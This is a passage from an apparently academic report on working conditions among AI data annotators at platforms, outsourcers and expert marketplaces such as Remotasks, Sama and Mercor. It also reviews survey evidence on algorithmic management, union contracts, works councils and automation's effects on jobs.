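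## Data annotation by platforms, outsourcers and expert marketplaces

In data annotation, an AI developer usually decides what it wants labelled, while another firm finds, pays and supervises the workers. The job therefore depends on the business models of two companies, unlike warehouse work at Amazon, which directly employs the workers whose pace it sets.

*A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, by Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, sorts the suppliers into six types using three criteria. The first is whether the AI developer runs the operation itself or buys it from outside. The second is whether an outside supplier specialises in AI data or sells other services too. The third is whether the workers are employees at a workplace or self-employed people who take tasks online. Amazon Mechanical Turk, for example, is an outside platform for all kinds of small online tasks, while Microsoft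 has an internal platform for its own products.

Two kinds of supplier don't fit this scheme well. Social-purpose outsourcers recruit refugees and other disadvantaged people, and advertise this to clients. *Who Powers AI?* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) counts 19 of them among 116 outsourcers that annotate data or moderate content. Expert marketplaces hire lawyers, scientists and other professionals to train language models. Their workers are self-employed, like platform workers, but the marketplaces interview applicants and usually advertise hourly pay.

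The table compares four firms. Remotasks is a platform run by the American company Scale AI, Sama employs annotators in Kenya and Uganda, Humans in the Loop is a Bulgarian social enterprise, and Mercor is a marketplace in San Francisco. (Sama could also count as a social-purpose firm, since its founder, Leila Janah, pioneered the "give work not aid" idea that Humans in the Loop follows.)

| | Remotasks | Sama | Humans in the Loop | Mercor |
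|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of instructions | Client and platform | Client, through managers | Client, through the company or a local partner | Client, through project managers |
| Way to question them | Little direct contact with clients | Through quality checkers and managers | Company email address or advisory board | Project chat channel |
| Pay | Per task | Wage | Per label with an hourly benchmark, or per hour | Usually per hour |
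| Monitoring | Checks on finished work | Software and human checkers | Figures on speed and accuracy | Software on the contractor's computer |
| Main risk of unpaid time | Waiting and rejected tasks | Gaps after a contract ends | Gaps between projects | Gaps between tasks and projects |

### A price for each label

Remotasks offered self-employed workers jobs such as outlining the cars and pedestrians in street scenes. On platforms like this, workers submit their tasks without coordinating with one another. A worker paid by the task who stops to ask what an instruction means earns nothing while waiting for the answer.

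Rebecca Tan and Regine Cabato interviewed 36 Remotasks workers in the Philippines for an August 2023 article in The Washington Post. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work they had finished. Scale replied that delays were "exceedingly rare" and that it was continually improving its pay system in response to workers' feedback. In March 2024, Rest of World reported that Remotasks had dropped whole countries, including Kenya, without explaining why.

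Scale also runs the platform Outlier. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* draws on internal messages and interviews with five current and former contractors, who complained of pay cuts, long unpaid introductions to new projects and less work. Meta had invested $14 billion in Scale, and two of Meta's competitors, OpenAI and Google, had paused their work with Scale. The contractors had no part in Meta's deal, but some of them probably lost work because of it.

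In California, annotators sued Scale, arguing that it treated them as independent contractors when they were legally employees. Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle, according to an article by the law firm King & Siegel, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement does not establish whether Scale broke the law.

When annotators earn a piece rate, whoever sets the rate also decides who gains from better software. For example, a hypothetical annotator earns $0.10 a label and completes 40 labels an hour, and pre-labelling then doubles that output to 80.

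| Illustrative case | Labels per hour | Rate per label | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling by hand | 40 | $0.10 | $4 |
| Pre-labelling, same rate | 80 | $0.10 | $8 |
| Pre-labelling, rate halved | 80 | $0.05 | $4 |
| Rate halved and more pre-labels fail | 60 | $0.05 | $3 |

If the rate stays the same, the worker's pay doubles. If the rate falls to $0.05, the worker checks twice as many labels for the same pay, and the client or the platform gets each label at half the price. The platform can cut the rate without announcing it, by offering the next batch at the lower rate.

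The last case assumes that approving a good pre-label takes 30 seconds and repairing a failed one takes three minutes. When one in ten fails, the average is 45 seconds, which gives 80 labels an hour. If the client then sends harder images and one in five fails, the average rises to a minute and the worker's earnings fall to $3 an hour. The worker loses income when the model makes more mistakes, and could avoid some of the loss by approving doubtful labels instead of repairing them. Under hourly pay, the employer would bear the cost of the extra repair time.

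Suppliers advertise even larger gains. Muldoon and colleagues report Sama's claim that machine learning makes its annotation process two to four times as efficient, while its competitor CloudFactory promises accurate labels five times faster. If output in the example rose fourfold, a platform could cut the rate from 10 cents to 2.5 cents and still truthfully say that hourly earnings had not fallen.

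### Salaried annotators and rising targets

An annotator on a fixed wage still gets paid when the images are difficult. But the employer can raise the labeling target, and someone who has to produce twice as many labels for the same wage is in much the same position as a platform worker whose rate per label has halved.

Annotation companies in India were raising targets in this way before ChatGPT existed. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 Indian annotators between December 2020 and July 2021 for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022). Most of them worked on data for self-driving cars. One annotator's target rose from 30 images a day to 40, then 50 and finally 65. Companies commonly raised the target as soon as most people could meet it, and the annotators had no say. When a checker rejected an image, it came back to the annotator the next morning but did not count towards that day's target. Annotators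 were not paid for the extra hours they worked to finish.

All 25 annotators had degrees, mostly in engineering or technology, and more than half had seen annotation as a first step towards becoming an AI engineer. Employers encouraged this hope. Job interviews included a programming test, although none of them had to program at work. Only one had moved into data science, by taking online courses.

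Managers of annotation companies said that workers typically stayed 12 to 18 months. One annotator said companies preferred new graduates because they were cheaper, and hired experienced people mainly for short projects. The annotators gained useful skills, such as looking through a whole folder of images before labelling the first one, but rarely earned more for their experience unless they were promoted. In the model of discretion and control, such employers have little reason to offer discretion.

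Sama seems to have valued experience more. When Muldoon and colleagues visited its offices in April and May 2023, a large share of its annotators had worked there for at least three to five years. The company recorded which kinds of annotation each person had learned, so it could quickly assemble a trained team for a new client. It treated laser-scan data as one of the hardest kinds to learn. An employer that sells this expertise loses some of it when an annotator leaves, but the study does not show that Sama's annotators had more freedom as a result.

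More recent evidence from the United States suggests that working for a contractor doesn't guarantee pay for idle time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report that the Alphabet Workers Union produced with the advocacy group TechEquity, presents a survey of 160 American data workers at contractors for large technology companies. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them when there were no tasks. Someone with the median pay and hours who waited another eight hours unpaid would average about $11.80 an hour over the 37 hours. The union has an interest in the result, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence that unpaid waiting happens than of how common it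 is.

### What Humans in the Loop changed

Humans in the Loop is a good test of how much a willing supplier can improve annotators' jobs. The company hires annotators in Bulgaria directly and finds others through local partners, mostly in western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. In 2023, 58% of its workers were in Syria.

Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford that scores companies on their working conditions, assessed the company between June 2024 and May 2025. Alyanak and colleagues report that it made 14 changes during this period and scored 6 out of 10. (The evidence from workers is thin. Only 19 answered the survey and six gave interviews, out of an average of about 125 active workers per quarter.)

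Humans in the Loop pays annotators by the label, but bases the price on a minimum hourly rate, which it raised from €4 to €5 in March 2025. Its partners run short trials to measure the average time per label. If the average were 90 seconds, each label would pay €0.125. Someone who needed two minutes would then earn only €3.75 an hour, so a minimum based on the average doesn't protect slower workers unless the company tops up their pay. The company has agreed to ask workers every quarter whether they received the promised hourly rate and how much work they had to redo.

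Fees were a bigger problem. The company had a minimum-pay policy, but its managers did not know how far it was failing until they asked workers what they actually received. One worker said that deductions took about 25% of the pay, and the company found that some could be losing up to 40%. It now limits partners' deductions for bank charges, currency conversion and related fees to 10%, and asks at least a tenth of its workers each quarter how much they received.

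The company also softened its penalties. A worker who signed up for a project and later withdrew could get a "strike", and three strikes meant no offers of work for six months. Since April 2025 it has made exceptions for illness, caring responsibilities and emergencies, if the worker can document them. Some workers at partner organisations had been unable to contact the company directly, so it promised them an email address for complaints and suggestions.

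The company has an advisory board for collective input, with a worker from each country, which meets online for an hour a month. A staff member chose the representatives from the applicants, though the company promised elections for the next board in early 2026. Some workers did not know the board existed. Fairwork gave the company no points for representation, partly because the company had not clearly said it would recognise and bargain with an independent union or similar body.

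Humans in the Loop also lost points for secure employment and sick pay because its annotators are freelancers who work from project to project. It aims to move at least 1% of them into permanent roles by 2028, which would be one or two people at its current size.

### The client's price and definition of quality

Humans in the Loop was able to raise its minimum pay by a quarter, so clients don't fully determine annotators' working conditions. But a supplier with a few small contracts can't easily promise annotators steady work if its clients buy one project at a time.

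Clients can also put pressure on suppliers by sending work back or ranking them against competitors. Suppose a client pays $1,500 for 10,000 labels. The supplier pays its annotators $1,000, spends $300 on management and checking, and keeps $200. If the client rejects a fifth of the labels and the supplier pays annotators to redo them, the extra $200 takes all of its profit. To pay for corrections, a supplier must charge more, give up profit or make fewer mistakes, while a less scrupulous competitor can make annotators redo the labels unpaid.

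Sama's work for OpenAI shows the gap between what a client pays and what a worker earns. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI's contracts with Sama specified $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said they could earn up to $3.74 after tax, and that the contract price also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Even at Sama's highest figure, less than a third of the price reached the annotator as take-home pay. Sama decided how to divide the money within the limit set by OpenAI's price.

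The two sides also disagreed about workload. Workers said they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. That works out to about two to four minutes for each disturbing passage by the workers' figure, and nearly eight by Sama's.

Accuracy targets can be as restrictive as prices. In India, data was usually about 98% accurate when it reached the client, after three rounds of checks, and some annotators said their companies expected no errors at all. Suppose 5% of the objects in a set of images are ambiguous under the client's instructions, and annotators' guesses about what the client wants are right half the time. Those guesses alone would make 2.5% of the labels wrong. The annotators would miss a 98% target even without careless mistakes, and only clearer instructions could fix this.

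One of the annotators interviewed by Wang and colleagues had a similar problem. The client rejected his team's labels for roadside grass because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction that the original instructions hadn't mentioned and that was hard to see in some images. The annotator argued that the difference wouldn't matter behind a fence, where a self-driving car would never go, but his superiors dismissed the objection as laziness. The client may have wanted the distinction for another purpose, but annotators had no direct way to ask.

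### Experts paid by the hour and watched on screen

AI companies began to hire more professionals because they needed training data for work that software can't easily check. Josh Dzieza explained this in a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, which the legal research site beSpacific quotes at length in *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. A program can test whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies pay people in each profession to write detailed criteria for a good answer.

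Mercor, founded in 2023, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms like Mercor offer specialists $100 an hour or more.

Dzieza's feature includes a writer he calls Katya, who had lost content marketing work to AI. A Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes her first job for Mercor. After an interview with an AI system, she had to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and grading criteria. Each task took hours. Nobody told her which company's model she was training or why, but she enjoyed the work, thought the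 pay was good and was counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

Hourly pay and monitoring probably go together here because the finished work is hard to judge. A client can't easily tell whether a lawyer needed three hours or five to write good criteria for a contract, so a marketplace that pays by the hour has a reason to check whether the lawyer was working.

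Contractors can still lose their income when a project ends. In November 2025 Mercor closed Musen, a large project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. The company blamed changes in the project's scope, according to *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). It then offered contractors work on a project called Nova at $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor quoted in Futurism's *Short Changed* said managers had kept telling them how happy the client was and that the work would last until the end of the year.

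Mercor gave reasons for the lower rate, including steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week at $21 would need more than 39 hours at $16 to earn the same. Steadier work could still be worth having if Musen had involved a lot of unpaid waiting, but the higher limit did not guarantee more hours. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor told reporters some of the details were inaccurate, without specifying which, and stressed that its work is temporary and project-based.

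The monitoring has led to lawsuits. After a data breach in 2026, contractors filed at least seven class actions against Mercor. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports allegations that the exposed data included screenshots of contractors' computers and that Mercor had shared monitoring data with clients. According to Law in Action, one contractor alleges that the required software, Insightful, recorded him using his bank account and health-insurance websites. If so, software meant to check whether people were working also captured private activity, which is easier when they use their own computers.

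Another plaintiff in the same case claims that managers and reviewers encouraged contractors to use real material from their other employers if they removed or changed identifying details. She says reviewers criticised her work as too short and vague when she tried to protect confidential information. A court would have to decide whether this happened, but a quality standard could plausibly limit professional judgement in this way, because an expert may know better than the reviewer what is safe to disclose.

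A separate lawsuit, filed in May 2026, accuses Mercor of wrongly treating more than 30,000 people as independent contractors (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). If such a claim succeeds, a marketplace may have to pay workers for more of the time that is now unpaid. That could improve their jobs or lead the company to use fewer workers.

Mercor also depends on its clients' decisions. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach, according to Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*. But Mercor has revenue of more than $80 million a month, so it can withstand a pause far more easily than a contractor who needs the income for next month's rent.

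### More judgement, sometimes more pay

Expert annotators get more say in one part of the work, which is deciding what counts as a good result. Katya's team helped to define a good answer, whereas a person drawing boxes around cars applies the client's definition of a car. The team was paid for its judgement, which could affect how a model answers very large numbers of people.

They did not gain comparable influence over the job. Katya couldn't find out who the client was, and had no say in the monitoring or in when the project ended. More skilled work does not reliably bring high pay either, since the same company that advertises high rates for specialists offered thousands of Musen contractors $16 an hour.

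Expert marketplaces are a difficult case for the simple version of the business-model claim, under which a company that sells expert judgement ought to have good reasons to trust and keep its experts. A marketplace can easily replace experts even when their skill is rare, because it has already recruited a large pool of people who are waiting for work. The experts also have fewer alternatives than their qualifications suggest. In August 2025 the job site Handshake reported that its listings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per listing had risen by 26%.

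Some experts are much freer to refuse bad terms than others. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes full-time employees earning extra money, laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees. A salaried lawyer can ignore an offer that arrives on a Sunday evening, but Katya accepted one with 45 minutes until the introductory call because her last project had just disappeared. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a passage from Dzieza's feature in which workers who had just received tasks at 7pm asked how long the tasks would last. One wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not", but nobody answered. In theory, these workers choose their own hours, but they lose the work if they are not awake when it arrives.

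### Does asking annotators improve the data?

The best evidence that workers' feedback improves data comes from *Prototype Tasks*, a field experiment published in 2017 by Snehalkumar Gaikwad and colleagues. Before posting a full set of online tasks, clients asked workers to try a few samples and comment on the design, then revised the tasks. The revised versions produced better work than the originals, so some errors that clients might have blamed on careless workers came from the clients' own instructions.

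The experiment used small online tasks, so it does not show how much feedback would help with laser scans or legal reasoning. But the reason it worked should apply widely. Annotators see hundreds of cases that the instruction writer did not think of, and a client who learns about an ambiguity early can settle it once instead of leaving each annotator to guess.

Outsourcers have an advantage here because their managers are in regular contact with the client. Muldoon and colleagues describe how quality checkers at an outsourcer can report cases that the instructions don't cover, so that the client can change the instructions. But the Indian annotators' feedback rarely reached anyone who acted on it, although one client adopted an annotator's suggestion for a magnifying-glass button. Most of the 12 AI practitioners in the same study thought that knowing more about how annotators worked would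 improve quality, but only one worked for a company that regularly told annotators how their labels had improved the model.

Time pressure can also stop annotators from using what they know. In the American survey, more than half of those whose employer set an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had not had adequate training. These are workers' own judgements, and nobody checked their labels against a correct set. A client could test accuracy fairly cheaply by giving two randomly chosen groups of annotators the same images and paying only one group for time spent asking questions. If that group made fewer errors, the client could compare the saving on rework with the cost of the extra time.

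Feedback about labels doesn't necessarily give annotators influence over their pay or targets, as those who tested their employer's tool in Bell's study found. Some annotators have therefore organised to put pressure on suppliers and clients. Kenyan annotators have formed the Data Labelers Association, and the Alphabet Workers Union represents some of the people who rate Google's products for its contractors. In January 2023 the union announced that raters at one contractor had won raises from as little as $10 an hour to about $14, after a campaign aimed at Google. This suggests that pressure on a client can win raises that a contractor might not offer by itself.

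Such campaigns depend on workers being able to find one another and talk about the job. According to the union's report on American data workers, confidentiality agreements discourage workers from speaking out. Organising is harder still on a marketplace, where a project may last only days and contractors may know each other only through a chat channel that the company controls.

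## What surveys of many employers and workers show

A study of one call centre or warehouse can show how an employer made its decisions, but not whether other employers with a similar business model decide the same way. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of employers can help answer that question, but they are less detailed, and a single manager or worker usually answers for the whole workplace.

### Managers in six countries

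The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The managers reported which of 15 kinds of software their firms used to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one kind, compared with 40% in Japan and an average of 79% in the four European countries.

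The differences between types of software are more informative than these totals. American firms used all three types about equally. In Europe, 67% of firms used software to monitor workers but only 35% used it to evaluate them, so at least 32% used it for monitoring but not evaluation. Similarly, some of the Indian call centres in Bell's study recorded agents' calls without using the software's scores in performance reviews.

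The OECD suggests that regulation, attitudes and negotiations with workers might explain why firms avoid the more consequential tools, but the survey can't separate these factors. Workers' resistance may matter, since it was the second most common reason that firms in Europe and Japan gave for using no such software. Cost was the most common reason everywhere, and a lack of skills was second in the United States.

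Almost two-thirds of firms that used the software said they consulted workers or their representatives about it. That could mean anything from a negotiation before the purchase to a meeting afterwards, and the survey did not measure what the consultation changed.

The main weakness is the broad definition, which counts a firm as a user even if its software only allocates shifts. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compares other surveys that asked different questions. One from 2024 found that algorithmic management affected 42% of EU workers, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. Another from the same year found it in only 14.5% of firms. Denmark has strong unions, so if these figures are roughly right, worker power does not keep the software out, though it may still affect how employers use it.

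The OECD's published results also do not compare firms by pay, turnover or training, so they can't test the business-model claim.

### A test among British firms

The closest thing to a direct test is a 2023 study by Hayton, Rohenkohl and colleagues for the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research institute. In *What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics*, they surveyed one senior executive at each of 1,012 firms with at least 20 employees to find out whether a firm's approach to managing people predicted how new technology affected its jobs.

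They measured that approach with 22 statements, which executives rated on a five-point scale from disagreement to agreement. The statements fall into five groups.

| Part of the score | Statements | What a high rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 3 | The firm treats employees as an investment |
| Informing | 3 | It tells staff how new technology will change their tasks |
| Consulting | 3 | Staff or their representatives can influence the final decision on technology |
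| Training | 6 | It spends more on training than its competitors |
| Empowerment | 7 | Employees have significant discretion in how they work |

Hayton and colleagues averaged the five parts into one score, which they call high-involvement HRM (human resource management). It covers much of what separates the high road from the low road, but not pay, turnover or the use of outside contractors. It also mixes the business model with worker input, so firms that differ in worker input can get the same score. For example, a firm that scores 5 on philosophy, training and empowerment but 2 on informing and consulting averages 3.8, the same as a firm that scores 3.8 on all five. The first firm trains and trusts its staff but chooses technology without them.

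To measure the outcome, job quality, interviewers asked executives at the 864 firms that had introduced AI, robots or other automation whether it would make the typical affected job better or worse, again on a five-point scale. They told the executives to consider pay, hours, interesting work, personal development and having a say. About 69% expected the job to get better and 5% expected it to get worse.

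Firms with a higher management score reported better effects on job quality. Each extra point was associated with a job-quality score 0.23 points higher, after allowing for sector, region, competitive pressure, outside support and the executive's opinion of the technology. Firms typically differed from the average management score by about half a point, which corresponds to only 0.12 points of job quality. All the factors in the model together explained 10% of the variation in job-quality scores. The link is in the direction the business-model claim predicts, but it is weak.

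The local supply of skills mattered too. Hayton and colleagues gave each region a readiness score for education, skills and internet access, which averaged 0.63. In their model, each extra point of enthusiasm for the technology changed its reported effect on job quality by:

−0.81 + 1.27 × readiness

The link between enthusiasm and job quality is almost exactly zero in an average region. It is +0.13 in a region with a readiness of 0.74 and −0.15 in one with a readiness of 0.52. The researchers think that employers who can hire skilled people have more reason to use AI to support them. If so, a firm's location, as well as its business model, can affect how it uses AI. The researchers also found that enthusiasm went with better jobs at firms with high management scores, but they report only a significance test for this link, not its size.

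Each firm's figures come from one executive's opinion of it. An executive with a favorable view of the firm may report that it treats its staff well, that its technology is excellent and that jobs are improving. There are signs of this in the data. The management score had a correlation of 0.57 with whether the firm could get outside help and finance for new technology, which has no obvious connection with how it treats employees, but only 0.19 with job quality.

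The sample is also unusual. The researchers deliberately included many large firms, and 79% of the sample had automated some mental work in the previous three years. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI and employee pay in the UK* reports that only about a third of British employers had invested in AI over five years, although the question in the firm survey also covered ordinary automation. Data collection ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

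Finally, nobody asked whether the software advised workers or gave them instructions. Hayton and colleagues cite research by Holm and Lorenz (2022) suggesting that AI raised the skill a job needed when it gave workers information to act on, and lowered it when it gave them instructions.

### Union members who know their contracts

For Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. He asked whether their contracts covered electronic monitoring or automated tools for tracking workers. About 38% reported at least one such term, and 42% did not know. The most common term, which 23% reported, required the employer to notify workers before introducing the tools. About 18% reported three or more terms.

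Among members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported these terms, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. This would make sense if many of the terms are older rules on monitoring, like those in American call centres, rather than union responses to recent AI.

Union members who reported more terms agreed more strongly that they had meaningful input into how technology was used at their job, by 0.31 points on a five-point scale for each extra term. The difference fell to 0.21 after Equitable Growth controlled for sector, union and personal characteristics. Terms on notification, explanation, access to data and the right to correct it were associated with more input. Limits on data collection and rights to dispute decisions were not, so a union can apparently protect its members from a tool without making them feel they have a say in it.

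Overall, 38% of members agreed that they had meaningful input and 34% disagreed. The most common single answer was strong disagreement.

However, the group without contract terms must include many people who didn't know what their contract said, because the analysis of input covered almost 1,500 of the 1,634 members. Members who take an interest in the union are more likely to know their contract and may also be more likely to speak up about technology. They would then report more terms and more input even if the terms had no effect.

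### Why union members report more monitoring

In an earlier survey of 1,273 American workers in 2024, Hertel-Fernandez found that union members were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring and 82% more likely to report that software regularly assigned their schedules and tasks. His two surveys do not show that unions cause either more surveillance or more influence over it, for reasons that apply to most of the research on this subject.

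One explanation is selection, meaning that the groups already differed in some other way. In a made-up example, employers monitor 60% of warehouse workers and 20% of office workers, unionized or not. Half of union members and a quarter of other workers work in warehouses, and the rest work in offices. Employers then monitor 40% of union members and 30% of other workers, so members are 33% more likely to be monitored even though the union makes no difference. Even if unions cut their members' monitoring by a tenth in both kinds of workplace, employers would still monitor 36% of members, compared with 30% of other workers.

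Reverse causation is also possible, where the supposed effect is really the cause. Heavy monitoring might persuade people to join a union. Similarly, an employer that already listens to its staff about technology may readily agree to put that in the contract.

Unionised and non-unionised workplaces may also not differ in how much they monitor workers. Hertel-Fernandez points out that union members may be more aware of monitoring because their contracts require the employer to tell them about it. In that case, a notification clause that worked would make unionised workplaces appear to monitor workers more in a survey.

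Following the same workers over time would help with all three problems. If monitoring rose before people joined a union, the union did not cause it. Employers' records of the software they use would show whether members were just better informed.

### What European service unions have negotiated

For *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues surveyed unions in UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, between May and September 2023. They asked about collective agreements as well as opinions. They received 148 responses from 32 countries, but only 90 respondents answered the detailed questions. Of those 90, 20% had an agreement that covered AI in their organisation or sector, and 69% had none.

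Unions were more than twice as likely as employers to have raised the subject of AI. Those already bargaining over it dealt mostly with privacy and personal data. Of the subjects unions wanted to negotiate but had not, the most popular was a right to challenge automated decisions, followed by advice from an outside data expert.

Brunnerová and colleagues also analysed 31 agreements that mention AI or algorithmic management. Most refer to technology only in general terms, but some in Italy, Germany, Norway and Spain have more detailed rules. The study is useful for finding wording that other unions could copy. But the researchers chose agreements because they had clauses on AI or algorithmic management, so the sample can't show how common such clauses are. Nobody compared these workplaces with similar ones that had no agreement.

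One of the more concrete examples comes from Britain and predates the survey. In 2019 the GMB union and the delivery company Hermes agreed that the automated payment system must guarantee drivers at least the minimum wage, and that drivers could contest the technology's decisions. The agreement changed what the software paid drivers, which a privacy clause limited to data collection might not have done.

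### Works councils and robots

In a sample of more than 20,000 European workplaces, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found that those with employee representatives used more advanced technology. Employers often worry that giving workers a say will delay new technology, but this association is in the opposite direction. The data cover a single point in time, so large and profitable employers may just be more likely to have both representatives and advanced technology.

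Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, have better evidence on cause, though for industrial robots rather than AI. They linked a survey of German workplaces to administrative records of the employees' careers. They followed workers whose plants first installed robots between 2015 and 2018, and compared them with similar workers in the same industry and occupation at other plants. They did this separately for plants with and without works councils, then compared the results.

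Works councils did not prevent plants from adopting robots. When a plant with a council adopted robots, its production workers became about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, while plants without councils saw no such gain. Productivity also grew faster afterwards at the plants with councils, which had bought better robots but not more of them.

Training also rose. Before the robots arrived, the share of workers in training was already about 5 percentage points higher at plants with councils. The gap widened to about 15 points during installation and later returned to about 5. Better management could explain the original gap, but it does not easily explain on its own why the gap tripled when the robots came.

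Findeisen and colleagues found that councils improved job retention only at plants where replacing workers was cheap. Where labour was scarce and replacement expensive, plants with and without councils kept similar shares of their staff. In the earlier model of discretion and control, high replacement costs give employers their own reason to keep people. This finding is the most useful one for the business-model claim because worker power mattered where that reason was weak.

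Plants with councils still differ from others, notably in size. In 2015, councils covered 9% of workers in plants with five to 50 employees but 89% in those with more than 500. Comparing changes over time accounts for permanent differences between plants, but it doesn't rule out that well-run plants handle new machines better. The study measured jobs, pay and training, not whether workers kept any discretion once the robots were running.

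The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes a project to study works councils and AI, a subject it calls "largely unstudied".

### Seventy-seven studies of automation

Surveys rarely capture how a manager decides what a machine is for, but studies based on interviews, documents and observation can. Martin Krzywdzinski, who also studied the motion sensors at LogisticsCorp, reviewed 77 such studies in *Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens* (2026). He selected them from 4,794 publications from 2000 to 2024.

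The effects varied across studies. Tasks became more complex in 24 studies and simpler in 16, while another 24 found no change or mixed results. Skill requirements rose more often than they fell, but clerical workers often lost skills, so workers in jobs that resemble call-centre work may lose skills too.

Managers' aims explain some of the variation. In eight warehouses that Berkers and colleagues studied, robots made the work simpler and more intense where managers cared only about efficiency. Where managers also considered job quality, workers mostly gained skills. This comparison comes close to testing the claim about business models, since the warehouses were in one industry and used robots for similar purposes. However, labour shortages and union pressure can lead managers to care about job quality, so managers' aims may not be the original cause.

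Employers' aims for an AI tool can also change after they buy it. Monod and colleagues described an AI assistant that a company introduced to help its sales staff. Managers learned that the assistant's data was useful for controlling the staff and began to use it for that.

Established routines can defeat management's plans for a new system. At a Swedish insurance company, staff used to swap files informally when a colleague was absent or needed help. Productivity fell after a new scheduling system assigned tasks to individuals and restricted access to the files. Management then let the system assign work to teams, which divided it among themselves. The workers had no formal right to be consulted, but they regained some discretion because the company's work had depended on it.

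Krzywdzinski also recorded whether each study mentioned workers taking part in the changes.

| What the studies found | Participation mentioned | Participation not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks became simpler | 0 of 21 | 16 of 43 |
| Skill requirements fell | 1 of 16 | 9 of 35 |
| Workload rose | 2 of 8 | 11 of 21 |

The difference is large, but a workplace may have had participation even if the study of it doesn't mention any. Companies proud of their methods may also be more willing to let researchers study them. Only two of the 77 studies closely examined unions or other representatives.

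The review covers English-language journals, and a third of its studies come from Scandinavia. Krzywdzinski also excluded studies of software that controls workers without automating their work. His conclusions therefore apply better to warehouse robots than to programs that score telephone calls.

### Does consultation cause better results?

The OECD has stated in a presentation that outcomes for workers are better when employers consult them about AI, which is a fair description of the surveys. For example, Cazes reports in the OECD's work on collective bargaining that among European companies using AI, those with worker representatives had better working conditions than those without.

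Nobody has yet shown across a large number of firms that consulting workers about AI improves the results, and better-run firms do seem to consult more. In the British survey, answers about consultation, training and investment in staff were so closely related that Hayton and colleagues could combine them into one score. The German plants with works councils trained more people even before they installed any robots. A firm that consults its workers is therefore likely to be doing several other things that improve jobs.

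The best evidence that worker power has an effect of its own comes from German research on robots, which looked at worker councils with legal rights. An employer can't ignore a council that can block dismissals as easily as it can ignore advice it chose to ask for.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an experiment at three German manufacturers. The experiment used a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works councillors discussed the settings and agreed on a design that they judged kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

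This shows that the two goals can be compatible, though managers may assume that they are not. But the experiment was a simulation, and the result depends on the participants' judgement. Companies that volunteer for such an experiment probably have fairly good relations with their works councils. Milanez recommends repeating it with more people, in other industries and countries.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) measured the use of generative AI in 35 European countries, where the share of workers using it ranged from under 3% to 25%. People whose occupations suited AI were more likely to use it, and this link was stronger where employees had influence over their organisation. Influence might make workers more willing to try AI, or help them find uses that managers would miss. But employers may also give more influence to people who would have tried it anyway.

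### How to separate the business model from worker power

A better study would need all four combinations of high-road and low-road employers with strong and weak worker representation. Researchers would record pay, turnover, length of training and the terms of client contracts before employers introduced AI. Afterwards they would check whether workers could overrule the software and whether managers used its scores to discipline them. The table uses invented percentages to show what researchers might find in call centres under each explanation.

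| Share of sites where agents can overrule the software | Only the business model matters | Only worker power matters | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| High road, strong representation | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| High road, weak representation | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Low road, strong representation | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Low road, weak representation | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The German results on job retention resemble the last column, because works councils made a difference only where employers could replace workers cheaply. Nobody knows whether the same is true of workers' discretion over how AI is used.

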